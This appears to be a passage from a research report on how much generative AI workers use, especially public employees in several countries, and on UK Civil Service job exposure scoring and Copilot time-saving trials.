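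Exposed occupations also employ more graduates and more people who work at a computer, so Henseke adjusted for these differences. Among people of the same age, sex and country, those in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference fell to 6.6 points after he adjusted for education and computer use, and to 4.9 points when he added industry, workplace size and type of employment. About half of the original difference therefore reflects who does these jobs and where. Exposure and all these factors together explained 23 percent of the variation between workers, so most of it remained unexplained, as in the American survey.

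Exposure also led to use more often where employees had a say in decisions. Henseke measured their influence by asking how often workers

- are consulted before managers set objectives,
- help to improve work processes,
- influence decisions that are important for their work,
- can apply their own ideas.

The pattern held even among people in the same occupation. The amount of routine work in a job made no such difference. The link between exposure and use was stronger in countries where more people regularly use computers and receive training at work.

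Having influence at work may not cause people to adopt AI, because managers may listen most to the confident and curious employees who would have tried it anyway. Henseke's list of factors also leaves out encouragement from employers. In Danish research he cites, use was substantially higher where employers provided AI tools and promoted them. The two findings are compatible, because staff in some workplaces start using AI on their own while staff in others wait for approval.

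Men used AI more than women (13.8 versus 9.7 percent), and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. The Danish researchers found a gap even between male and female colleagues with the same mix of tasks, which no exposure score could predict.

### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies can also study use directly, by having a program sort users' conversations into O\*NET tasks. This avoids relying on people's memories and covers vast numbers of conversations. Yet when Bick and colleagues compared the task shares in their survey with the companies' published data, the correlations were only 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The companies' figures also correlated weakly with each other, at between 0.08 and 0.38.

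Exposure scores and chat logs differ partly because they measure different things. A task's share of all chats depends on how many people do the task, what proportion of them use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose 100 people write letters and 20 others write code. Ten people in each group use AI for their task, the letter writers with one chat each and the coders with ten. Coding then accounts for 100 of the 110 chats, or 91 percent, although the same number of people use AI for each task. The logs also leave out the 100 people who don't use AI, so they can't provide an adoption rate.

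Sorting the chats by task causes further errors, because the program usually doesn't know the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with data for a research project, the correct O\*NET task is researching topics in her field, but the program is likely to choose "analyse data", which O\*NET assigns to other occupations. Editing documents makes up 15 percent of OpenAI's chats, although only 2.4 percent of American workers have jobs that O\*NET lists as including this task. Other workers edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report. If researchers use the chats to work out which occupations use AI, they attribute AI use by lawyers, civil servants and many others to editors.

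The low correlations make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a few such catch-all tasks dominate them. A single task accounts for half to two thirds of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data. When Bick and colleagues compared only the order of the tasks, the correlations rose to 0.35–0.57 with the survey and 0.62–0.69 between companies. The logs are therefore a better guide to which tasks people commonly use AI for than to how common each use is.

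Each company also sees only its own customers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, estimated how employment had changed in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, using chat logs to measure exposure. Changing only the platform that supplied the logs changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9, and logs from one company's consumer and business customers gave estimates with opposite signs. Similarly, Anthropic never observed Claude authorising drug refills, but its data can't show whether doctors do this without AI or with another company's medical product.

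Some researchers combine chat logs and theoretical exposure into a single score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns against treating such a score as independent evidence of adoption, because it includes theoretical exposure, which is the prediction being tested.

Surveys also have weaknesses. People forget, and they may hide AI use that their employer forbids. Bick and colleagues also asked about at most ten tasks per job. But surveys include people who don't use AI and record respondents' occupations, and testing exposure scores requires both.

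### What exposure predicts well and badly

Exposure scores work best for comparing broad groups of occupations. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with a separate survey of about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Engineers and people in business and finance had high exposure and high use, while manual and personal service workers had low exposure and low use. Henseke and colleagues also found that in Britain a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the predicted chance of using AI by 12 percentage points, and that older measures did not significantly improve the prediction.

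The scores are less reliable for comparing different kinds of office work. Hartley and colleagues found that managers used AI more than their exposure scores implied, while administrative staff used it less. The other American survey found the same shortfall among receptionists and secretaries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. It raises doubts about forecasts like Deloitte's and Reform's, which predicted that administrators would be the first public employees to lose work to machines.

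Predictions about employment are the least reliable. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in American job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. Henseke and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 British job postings were 5.5 percent lower than they would have been if hiring in exposed occupations had followed its earlier pattern. The two countries may differ, but the studies also used different exposure scores, and the choice of scores can change the result. Yin and colleagues estimated that exposure had significantly reduced employment in American counties when they used one model's ratings. With another model's ratings and the same county data, they estimated a small increase that could have been due to chance.

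Exposure scores also don't account for the employer. Hartley and colleagues found high rates of AI use in education but much lower rates in government, where many people do the kind of paperwork that the 2023 raters considered highly exposed.

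## Generative AI use among public-sector workers in ten countries

The low rate of AI use that Hartley and colleagues found in American government is an average over many different jobs. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed public employees in the UK in November 2023 and in ten countries in March 2025. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues report in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) that 68 percent of the 3,362 people in the second survey had used generative AI at work. Use ranged from 88 percent in technology to 49 percent in social welfare and housing. Far fewer people said that their employer had adopted AI.

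### Who answered

Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, in this case about £1.20 for seven minutes. Roughly 1,000 respondents worked in the UK, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 in seven EU countries, including only 59 in France. Everyone answered in English. Almost two thirds were under 40, and a third worked in education. The researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's public workforce.

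People who take online surveys for money probably use new software more than their colleagues do, and the American results suggest that this skews the figures a great deal. In the Turing sample, 74 percent of Americans had used some kind of AI at work by March 2025. The polling firm Gallup, which picks its panel at random, got much lower figures. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 28 percent of American public employees used AI at least a few times a year in mid-2024, and 43 percent did so in late 2025. The Turing figure includes people who had tried AI and stopped, but across the whole sample they accounted for only 11 of the 74 points.

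The percentages are therefore too high to describe public employees in general. Comparisons between professions are safer because all the respondents came from the same website, though its users may represent some professions less well than others. Hospital porters who take online surveys, for example, are probably less typical of their profession than civil servants who do.

Generative AI use was 84 percent in South Africa and 55 percent in the UK. Age explains part of this gap, because young people used AI more and half of the South African respondents were under 30, compared with an eighth of the British ones. But applying the survey's average rate for each age group to both countries produces a gap of only about 6 points, so most of the 29-point difference must have other causes. Esnaashari and colleagues mention national digital strategy and the labour market as possible causes but have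 no data on either.

### Workers ahead of their employers

The table compares people's own use with what they said about their employers. Esnaashari and colleagues give overall employer figures only for technology and finance. The other figures in the last column are averages of the regional results, weighted by the number of respondents in each region.

| Profession | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
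|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and digital services | 191 | 88% | 66% |
| Education | 1,132 | 79% | about 32% |
| Infrastructure and transport | 154 | 69% | about 35% (without the EU) |
| Healthcare and public health | 682 | 64% | about 39% |
| Environment and natural resources | 118 | 64% | about 33% |
| Economic and financial management | 152 | 62% | about 45% |
| Legislation and governance | 265 | 59% | about 34% |
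| Public safety and security | 326 | 53% | about 29% |
| Social welfare and housing | 188 | 49% | about 36% |

The mix of countries affects this ranking a little. About half of the technology staff were South African, and more than half of the social welfare and housing staff were British. But the difference between education and social welfare appears within countries too. In the United States, 83 percent of education staff had used some form of AI, compared with 45 percent of social welfare and housing staff. In the UK, the figures were 70 and 54 percent.

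In every region, more people used generative AI than said their organisation had adopted AI. The gap was largest in the EU, at 65 percent compared with 19 percent. Some of this may come from people who don't know that their employer has adopted AI. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 21 percent of American employees chose "don't know" when Gallup asked a similar question in late 2025. EU respondents may have been especially uncertain, because only a quarter of them supervised anyone. But even if another fifth of them worked for organisations that had adopted AI without their knowledge, the EU share would rise only to about 40 percent.

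The main reason for the gap is probably the way public bodies buy technology. An agency that wants new software normally has to define what it needs, choose a supplier, satisfy its security and data protection officers, and connect the product to old record systems, whereas an employee can try ChatGPT with just a browser. Bright, Enock and colleagues, who ran the Turing Institute's first survey, argued in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) that adoption by individual employees reverses the usual order, in which a central office buys a system for a defined purpose and staff have to fit their work around it. They thought the change might suit public employees, who value discretion over how they do their jobs.

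A worker who picks her own AI tool also has to judge its risks alone, and she probably uses it under terms written for consumers. The consultancy Public First surveyed 3,335 public employees in a different set of ten countries in late 2025. Its *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) reports that in organisations that provided few approved tools, 64 percent of the keenest AI users logged in with personal accounts and 70 percent used AI for work without their manager knowing. Google, which sells AI tools, sponsored the survey, and Public First's recommendations include buying more such tools, but the hidden use is consistent with the Turing results.

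Blocking consumer AI tools on work devices doesn't entirely stop people from using them. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey of 130 Scottish public employees, most of whom used Microsoft's Copilot because their employers had approved it. Some said their employers blocked everything else, but 21 percent of respondents used personal AI tools for work at least occasionally. Almost one in five of those who considered their organisation's rules clear also used personal tools, which suggests that some people understand the rules and ignore them.

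Employers have begun to catch up, at least in the United States. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 percent of all American employees used AI at work in August 2026, while 49 percent said their organisation had introduced it. These figures include private companies, so the gap may be wider in government, but the pattern of March 2025 could be temporary.

### Emails, documents and minutes

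Public employees use generative AI mainly for paperwork. More than 70 percent of users in the Turing survey wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read or edit documents and to write reports. Staff in social welfare and housing, who used it least overall, often used it for meeting minutes. In every profession, people were least likely to use it to work directly with the public.

That last result depends partly on how people classify their work. A housing officer who uses ChatGPT to draft a reply to a tenant may well count this as writing an email rather than dealing with the public. The survey therefore shows that few people use AI while dealing with someone, but much of the text written with its help may still reach the public.

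Four out of five users said generative AI had made them more productive, and two thirds said it gave them more time for creative or enjoyable work. But 29 percent said others expected more of them because of it. In South Africa, where people used it most often, more than half said this, compared with under a fifth elsewhere. So if users are right about the time they save on emails, that time may go into more work.

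### Frontline staff

Frontline workers, who deal directly with the public, used generative AI at least as much as other staff. Esnaashari and colleagues first call the difference not statistically significant, but later describe frontline staff as slightly more likely to use it, at 71 percent compared with 64. With more than 2,000 frontline respondents and 1,200 others, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of seven points. Perhaps the difference was significant in the raw figures but not in a regression that adjusted for other characteristics.

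The mix of countries explains only about one point of the gap. Teachers may explain more of it, because education was by far the largest profession in the sample, had high AI use and consists largely of frontline jobs. If so, the result reflects schools and universities more than frontline work in general.

Kemp reports Gallup's finding that in late 2025, 66 percent of American employees whose jobs could be done remotely used AI, compared with 32 percent of those whose jobs could not. This seems to conflict with the Turing finding, but dealing with the public is different from working away from a desk. A benefits caseworker both interviews people and writes up the interviews, and can use a chatbot for the write-up. A refuse collector has little to write and is also unlikely to be on Prolific. The Turing finding is therefore good evidence that contact with the public doesn't keep people from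 using AI for the rest of their job, but it isn't good evidence that they use AI for the contact itself.

### The same professions at the bottom

The Turing Institute's 2023 survey found a similar ranking when far fewer people used AI. Bright and colleagues questioned 938 British public employees, also through Prolific, and 22 percent were using generative AI. The share was 36 percent in universities, 31 percent in schools, 17 percent in the National Health Service (NHS), 12 percent in the emergency services and 11 percent in social care. The survey recorded where people worked but not their jobs, so some of the school staff may have worked in IT or personnel.

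Esnaashari and colleagues describe British use as rising from 22 to 55 percent in 16 months. That somewhat overstates the growth, because the first figure covers only people who were using generative AI at the time, while the second seems to include people who had stopped. Across all regions, about 15 percent of people who had tried some form of AI at work had stopped using it. If the same was true of generative AI in the UK, current use there was about 47 percent, still more than double the earlier figure. The second survey also covered more professions.

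An American survey from 2024 found even larger differences. Giesecke (2024), in *AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, presents over 1,000 responses from employees of state and local governments, school districts and public universities in 12 states. About 26 percent used generative AI for work:

| Job | Used generative AI for work |
|---|---|
| University staff other than faculty | 71% |
| University faculty | 60% |
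| Procurement staff | 44% |
| Finance or budget staff | 27% |
| Public defenders and prosecutors | 20% |
| Judges and court staff | 13% |
| Case and social workers | 9% |
| Corrections officers | 6% |
| Law enforcement | 4% |
| Facilities and property managers | 0% |

The sample had about a thousand people in more than 20 kinds of job, so some groups must be very small, and the difference between 0 and 6 percent could easily be chance. The broad pattern is less likely to be chance because it resembles the British one. University staff were at the top in both countries, and social workers and police officers were near the bottom.

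Many American public employees have only recently started to use these tools. Before their first course with InnovateUS, a non-profit organisation that trains public employees, people were asked about their experience with generative AI, and 106,300 responses were collected between June 2024 and May 2026. Just over half had never used it, and another 14 percent had tried it only outside work (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). These figures pool two years in which use grew quickly, and beginners may be especially likely to sign up for a course, so the share of all public employees who had never used AI was probably lower by 2026.

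### Permission, training or the work itself

In mid-2024, New Jersey's state government emailed 63,617 of its employees to ask why they didn't use generative AI, and 5,158 replied. According to the NJ AI Task Force's *Your Future of AI* (2024), 79 percent of respondents had never used it at work. The table shows the main reason given by people who never or rarely used it, next to the reasons InnovateUS recorded.

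| Reason for not using generative AI | New Jersey, 2024 | InnovateUS, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not apply to my work | 26% | 28% |
| I don't know whether I am allowed to | 22% | 19% |
| I don't know how | 18% | 23% |
| I had not heard of it | 14% | – |
| My employer prohibits it | 3% | – |
| I have no computer or other technology at work | 1% | – |

Hardly any of the New Jersey workers who gave a reason for not using generative AI cited a ban. Seven times as many were unsure of the rules, which their employer could easily clarify. In total, 57 percent of those who gave a reason lacked permission, skills or any knowledge of generative AI. If all of them had started using it, the share of users would have risen from about 21 percent to about 66 percent. That is an upper limit, because some people might still have no use for a chatbot after learning that they were allowed to use one.

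Some of the people who said that AI did not apply to their work may not have known what it could do. More than two thirds of the New Jersey respondents processed or analysed data, and 79 percent had never used generative AI at work, so at least 47 percent must have handled data without using it in their jobs. *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026) notes that InnovateUS participants with little experience of AI knew of few uses for it beyond writing reports and summarising files.

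Guidance is lacking in other countries too. More than half of the Turing respondents, and 65 percent of the British ones, said there was not enough guidance. In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, a factsheet on the 345 British employees in its survey, about two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for, and 54 percent had received no AI training. Governments had published plenty of documents by then, but few employees had read them. Britain issued a generative AI framework for central government in January 2024, but 14 months later only 8 percent of British respondents in the Turing survey said they had heard of it. Nine percent of American respondents also said they had heard of the British framework, which suggests that even these low figures include some people who claimed to know documents they had never seen.

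But missing guidance doesn't explain the differences between professions very well, because people don't always use AI most where employers have done most to introduce it. In the UK, 43 percent of staff in social welfare and housing said their organisation had adopted AI, compared with 27 percent in education, yet education staff used it more. In Giesecke's survey, about half of respondents did not know whether their organisation had any policy to limit the risks of AI, and the share was almost the same among those who used AI. Many public employees evidently start using AI without waiting for rules.

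Many workers also show little interest in AI tools that their employers provide. When the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US federal government, gave its staff a chatbot, about 35 percent tried it in the first five weeks, and GSA researchers found that the median user sent only six prompts. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* covers 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Among non-users whose employers provided AI tools, 39 percent did not believe AI could help with their work, and 43 percent had ethical objections to using it. Training or a clearer policy would not necessarily change those objections.

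Support from managers seems to affect how often people use AI more than whether they use it at all. In American public organisations that had adopted AI, Makridis found that 65 percent of employees with supportive managers used it at least several times a week, compared with 37 percent of those without such support. The shares who used it at least a few times a year were much closer, at 88 and 78 percent. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a longer analysis of Gallup's data across all sectors, found that employees who saw a clear AI strategy in their organisation were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after adjusting for personal characteristics. Part of this difference may arise because people who use AI every week have more reason to notice their employer's strategy.

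The nature of the work therefore seems to explain more of the difference between professions, while permission, training and support explain more of the difference between people who do similar work. Missing guidance is also a bigger obstacle in some jobs than in others. A teacher can ask a chatbot for fractions exercises without mentioning a pupil, but a social worker who wants help with a case note has to decide whether she may paste in a family's private details. If nobody has told her, the safe choice is to write the note herself.

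## How tasks are combined in UK Civil Service jobs

People in the same profession can spend their weeks on quite different tasks, and surveys by profession do not record the difference. Ledingham and colleagues studied these differences using 283,484 job adverts that 83 British government departments posted between February 2018 and May 2026. Departments advertise most vacancies on one website, in a common format that gives the department, profession and grade and describes the duties. The researchers had language models list the tasks in each advert and estimate how much of each task AI could do. The results, in the August 2026 version of their paper, test whether anyone can forecast automation from job titles.

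### Scoring 2.7 million tasks

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted about 2.7 million tasks from the adverts, an average of 9.6 each. Claude and seven other models, from companies including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, scored each task from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A task's final score is the average of all eight.

The researchers averaged scores across models because a single model's scores are unstable. Sonnet 4.6's scores averaged 0.27, while those from Meta's and Alibaba's models averaged 0.44. The models agreed more on how to rank tasks by exposure, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.87 for each pair of rankings. They disagreed most about junior clerical tasks such as photocopying and scanning. About half of the models gave these tasks scores near zero, typically because someone has to be there in person, and the other half gave them high scores.

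The scores also go out of date quickly. When the researchers rescored 10,000 adverts with older versions of two of the models, tasks scored about 0.1 lower on average, and the ranking of jobs changed more than it did between two current models from different companies.

Fifteen people who develop and evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 tasks from ten jobs, using the same instructions as the models. Their average scores correlated at 0.89 with those of the models. The researchers also split the reviewers at random into groups of eight and seven, 500 times, to see how closely people agreed with each other. The smaller group's average scores correlated at 0.87 with the models' and at 0.89 with the larger group's. Single reviewers were much less reliable, with an average correlation of 0.66 with the consensus.

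The eight models together can therefore stand in for a panel of AI specialists, but the specialists may be wrong. Nobody had an AI system attempt the 71 tasks, and people who build AI tools may not know what a prison officer's job involves. Adverts are also an imperfect record of a job, because managers write them to attract applicants. Ledingham and colleagues suspect that adverts tend to leave out routine administration, which would make the jobs look less exposed than they are.

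### Mean exposure and dispersion in one job

An advert seldom specifies how long each task takes. Ledingham and colleagues assumed that the duties listed first take up the most time, and gave each task three quarters of the weight of the one before it. In a job with *n* tasks, the weight of task *j* is

w(j) = 0.75^(j−1) / (1 + 0.75 + … + 0.75^(n−1))

If x(j) is the score of task *j*, the job's mean exposure μ and its within-job dispersion σ² are

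μ = w(1)x(1) + … + w(n)x(n)

σ² = w(1)(x(1) − μ)² + … + w(n)(x(n) − μ)²

Here is the calculation for an invented complaints officer whose advert lists four tasks:

| Task, in the advert's order | Weight | Score | Weight × score | Weight × (score − mean)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to written complaints | 0.366 | 0.7 | 0.256 | 0.0176 |
| Work out from the files what went wrong | 0.274 | 0.5 | 0.137 | 0.0001 |
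| Talk to upset complainants | 0.206 | 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.0162 |
| Decide on compensation | 0.154 | 0.3 | 0.046 | 0.0050 |
| Whole job | 1 | – | 0.48 | 0.039 |

By this estimate AI could do 48 percent of the job. A job with four tasks scored 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would have the same mean exposure but a dispersion of only 0.001. The complaints officer could leave much of the drafting to AI and spend more time talking to complainants. The worker in the second job has no such task to move to, because AI could do about half of each one.

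The assumption about order can greatly affect the exposure score for a single job. If the advert listed the officer's tasks in reverse, mean exposure would fall to 0.38, although the work would be the same. The factor of 0.75 comes from conversations with hiring managers, and the researchers had no records of working time to test it against. They got similar results for the Civil Service as a whole with other values for the factor.

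### Four groups of jobs

After weighting the adverts to match the actual workforce, Ledingham and colleagues put the average job's exposure at 36 percent. They then sorted the jobs into four groups by mean exposure and dispersion, or how much exposure varies across a job's tasks. Among the most exposed quarter of jobs (mean exposure of 0.417 or more), the 25 percent with the least dispersion formed the displacement group, and the rest formed the augmentation group. Among the less exposed jobs, the 25 percent with the most dispersion formed the concentrated group, in which a few tasks are highly exposed and most are not. The rest formed the insulated group.

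| Group | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Mean exposure | Dispersion | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 30,730 | 0.484 | 0.0065 | Plan for fewer posts, retrain staff |
| Augmentation | 92,197 | 0.473 | 0.0193 | Redesign the job |
| Concentrated | 92,053 | 0.346 | 0.0272 | Automate a few tasks |
| Insulated | 276,730 | 0.319 | 0.0095 | Offer general-purpose assistants |

The cut-offs are conventions that fix the size of each group in advance, so the table doesn't show that AI threatens the 30,730 civil servants in the displacement group. That group is a quarter of a quarter, or 6.25 percent, of the 491,710 staff in the study, whatever their scores. If the researchers had drawn their lines at a tenth instead of a quarter, it would have contained 1 percent of staff, and at a half it would have contained 25 percent. They describe the grouping as one of several possible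 illustrations. About 81,000 staff have jobs just inside the insulated group, and a small shift in either line would move many of them out of it. The invented complaints officer is in the augmentation group, but would be in the concentrated group if the advert listed the same tasks in reverse order.

The name "displacement" also overstates what the figures show. Jobs in that group are hardly more exposed than those in the augmentation group, and the two groups differ almost entirely in how much exposure varies across a job's tasks. The reasoning is that workers with some unexposed tasks can spend their freed time on those, while workers whose tasks are all equally exposed cannot. Yet in a typical displacement job, AI could do roughly half of each task and a person would still have to do the rest. An employer might need fewer people for such work but could not easily do without people altogether.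 A job that combines tasks AI can do completely with tasks it can't do at all might be easier to break up, because a manager could automate the first kind and give the second to colleagues.

### What a job title leaves out

Ledingham and colleagues found that 65.3 percent of the total variance in tasks' exposure scores was between tasks in the same job and 34.7 percent was between jobs. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0 percent of the total variance, and adding the department raised this to 13.4 percent. Seniority made little difference, with average exposure between 0.30 and 0.37 in every grade.

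Forecasts by occupation, such as Deloitte's and Reform's, don't account for these differences. A job title can also be a poor guide to exposure. Ledingham and colleagues scored the standard task lists for economists and got an average of 0.53 with the American list and 0.61 with the international one. The 2,818 adverts for economists in British government averaged 0.39.

The figure of 4.0 percent probably understates how much of the variance good job titles could explain. More than half of civil servants belong to one profession, "operational delivery", which includes prison officers, border officials and jobcentre staff. Any forecaster would treat these as separate occupations. Errors in scoring single tasks also inflate the variance within jobs. But even perfect job titles would explain none of the differences between tasks in the same job, which make up most of the total variance.

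A forecast by job title might still get the total amount of exposed work about right if its errors for different jobs cancelled out, but it could not show how that work is distributed. If a third of an office's work is exposed, that could mean all of the work of a third of the employees, or a third of each employee's work. The employer could cut posts fairly simply in the first case, but in the second it would have to reassign tasks first. The British figures suggest that the second case is much more common.

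Results can look different when researchers start from occupations. Dobbs, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Canada's 1.1 million public sector workers in *Adoption Ready*, a study for The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University. According to Global Government Forum's *Canadian government jobs highly exposed to AI, finds study* (2025), they estimated that 74 percent were highly exposed to AI, compared with 56 percent of the whole Canadian labour force.

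The Canadian figure is a share of workers and the British average of 36 percent is a share of work, so the two do not contradict each other. If every job were 36 percent exposed and the threshold for "highly exposed" were 30 percent, all workers would count as highly exposed. The Canadian result is more informative when it compares public employees with the whole labour force, since it uses the same threshold for both. Public employees are more exposed, presumably because more of them work in offices.

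Canadian research on exposure often adds a second measure, complementarity, for how likely AI is to help workers in an occupation instead of replacing them. It is high where mistakes have serious consequences or where workers are responsible for other people's safety. Within-job dispersion does not account for any of this, so a court official whose tasks were all equally exposed would fall into the British displacement group even if the law required a person to make every decision. But complementarity usually has the same value for everyone in an occupation, so it misses differences between their jobs. A department would need both measures to judge which jobs AI might replace.

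The Dais' *Adoption Ready Executive Brief* (2025) recommends that public bodies first try AI on repetitive, low-risk, high-volume tasks, and that they keep revising their job classifications as the work changes. The British results especially support the second recommendation, because the existing classification by profession and grade explains so little.

### Fewer adverts for more exposed jobs

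If AI were replacing civil servants, departments would probably stop filling vacancies before they dismissed anyone. Ledingham and colleagues therefore checked whether departments advertised fewer posts in more exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They divided the adverts into 949 kinds of job, each a combination of department, profession and grade, and gave each kind its average exposure from before the release. Their model of the number of posts advertised in a month is, in simplified form,

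arcsinh(posts) = a(job) + b(month) + β₁ × mean exposure + β₂ × dispersion

The arcsinh function behaves much like a logarithm but is also defined when a month has no adverts. The term a(job) is the usual level for that kind of job, and b(month) captures anything that affected all recruitment that month, such as a general hiring freeze. The two β values, which are separate for each year after the release, measure whether more exposed or more varied jobs departed from their usual level that year.

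The effect of exposure was weak in the first year and could have been due to chance. In the second year, a kind of job with three posts a month had 10.4 percent fewer posts than otherwise expected if its mean exposure was one standard deviation (about five percentage points) higher. The effect remained statistically significant in the third and fourth years. It also held in many checks, including some that allowed for the pandemic and for a separate trend in administrative grades.

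This does not prove that AI caused the fall, because the researchers had no data on which departments used it. The timing also raises doubt, because the second year they studied ran from November 2023 to October 2024, and departments began their largest trial of Microsoft's AI assistant only around the end of it. AI could still have contributed, since some staff were already using ChatGPT on their own, and managers may have held back posts because they expected AI to take over the work. But ministers were also trying to shrink the Civil Service for reasons unrelated to AI, and such cuts could easily fall more heavily on highly exposed office jobs. Recruitment for more and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge shortly before ChatGPT's release.

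Dispersion had no reliable effect on recruitment. In the second year, jobs with more varied tasks had an estimated 3.5 percent more posts, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The distinction between displacement and augmentation depends on the idea that varied tasks protect a job, and the recruitment data so far offer little support for that idea.

A count of adverts also does not show changes in the work itself. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes between employers who change the mix of jobs they advertise and those who change the tasks within comparable jobs. The British analysis fixes each job's exposure at its level before ChatGPT, so it can detect only changes in the mix of jobs.

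### Redesigning jobs on paper

To explore how the tasks themselves might change, Ledingham and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 redesign 10,000 jobs from the augmentation group. They told the model to identify tasks that AI could now do, replace them with new ones that would make the job more productive, and then propose further work if this freed any time. They withheld the exposure scores because, in a pilot, the scores had influenced which tasks the model replaced.

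One official, in a team that analyses data about government staff, spent an estimated 11 hours a week on regular reports. In the redesign, AI wrote the reports and she reviewed them, which supposedly took under four hours. The model filled the rest of the time with four new tasks, including a weekly audit of data quality and a plan for the team's software. The researchers estimated that the exposure of her job fell only from 0.35 to 0.34.

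The other redesigns followed much the same pattern. The model replaced only 12 percent of tasks, and two thirds of the replacements explicitly involved reviewing or checking what AI had produced. It filled the freed time mostly with routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers and writing regular summaries. The added work scored 0.55 for exposure, compared with 0.41 for the tasks that stayed, which means AI could do the added work more easily. Administration fell from 30.0 to 24.6 percent of working time, while assurance, which covers audits and quality checks, rose from 8.7 to 14.5 percent.

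When the researchers told the model to add only work that AI could not already do well, the share of additional tasks involving direct contact with people rose from about 23 to 44 percent. Managers could give the same instruction, so automation does not inevitably lead to the reporting and monitoring that a language model suggests when nobody has decided how to use the freed time.

In a second exercise, the researchers used a model to redesign 80 whole teams and instructed it to cut one post from each. Headcount therefore fell by 6.4 percent, but the number of distinct jobs fell by 17.7 percent because the model mostly merged overlapping jobs. Junior posts fell by 13.6 percent, while senior posts rose slightly. The model never cut a senior post, although 54 of the teams had one. The most common new work was again checking automated output and handling the cases the automation got wrong. That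 work requires people who know the subject well, and many of them learned it in the junior posts that the redesign removed.

No manager or postholder reviewed any of these redesigns. The estimates of checking time are especially weak because nobody measured it. In the reporting example, the figure of under four hours comes from the new task's position near the end of the job's task list. If reviewing the reports properly took eight hours, most of the freed time would disappear.

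### Trials of office assistants

Several departments have tested how much time AI saves, mostly with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes the largest trial, which gave licences to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies in late 2024. Users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of a standard working day.

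That is far less than the 36 percent of work that Ledingham and colleagues estimate AI could do. They multiplied each salary by the job's exposure and valued the exposed work at £7.5 billion a year, out of a total salary bill of £21.1 billion. They present this as a measure of technical potential, and a general office assistant realised little of it in the trials. The estimate and the trial result are not strictly comparable, since the estimate covers all AI systems of early 2026 and the trial tested one product more than a year earlier.

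Even the 26 minutes may be too high, because it relies on users' own estimates and the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows how adjusting such estimates can lower them. The department handed out 1,000 licences, and 300 people returned usable diaries in which they recorded each use of Copilot and estimated how long the task would have taken without it. Evaluators then counted the time as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This changed the average result for generating an image from 1.5 hours saved to half an hour lost.

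The evaluators also watched six users and five non-users do set tasks, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot:

| Task | Saving in the diaries, after adjustment | Observed time with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.8 hours | 13 and 42 minutes | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7.5 and 7.7 minutes | 4.3 and 4 |
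| Data analysis | 0.6 hours | 25 and 21 minutes | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 11 and 19 minutes | 1.5 and 5 |

So few people took part in the test that each average could reflect one participant's skill. Still, the data analysis results are a reason for caution about relying on diaries. In their diaries, users reported saving more than half an hour on data analysis, but Copilot users in the test did it more slowly and less accurately. Copilot saved time on presentations in the test, but the slides were much worse, so time savings need to be measured alongside the quality of the work.

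Usage records show that Copilot users in the department took an average of 1.14 actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to produce the daily saving of 26 minutes, but users estimated that they saved about 12 minutes on an email. Staff elsewhere may have used Copilot more. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement.

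The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a stronger design. It compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 similar staff without a licence, adjusting for their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is presumably an average per task, not a total, because the estimated savings were 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 minutes for writing emails.

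If so, the figures look too high. Someone who did all eight tasks every day and saved 19 minutes on each would save about two and a half hours, yet only 30 percent of users said they saved more than an hour a day in total. Both groups estimated their own time, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. It also gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have worked faster anyway. The comparison group is an improvement on the earlier trials, but the results are still people's estimates rather than observed output.

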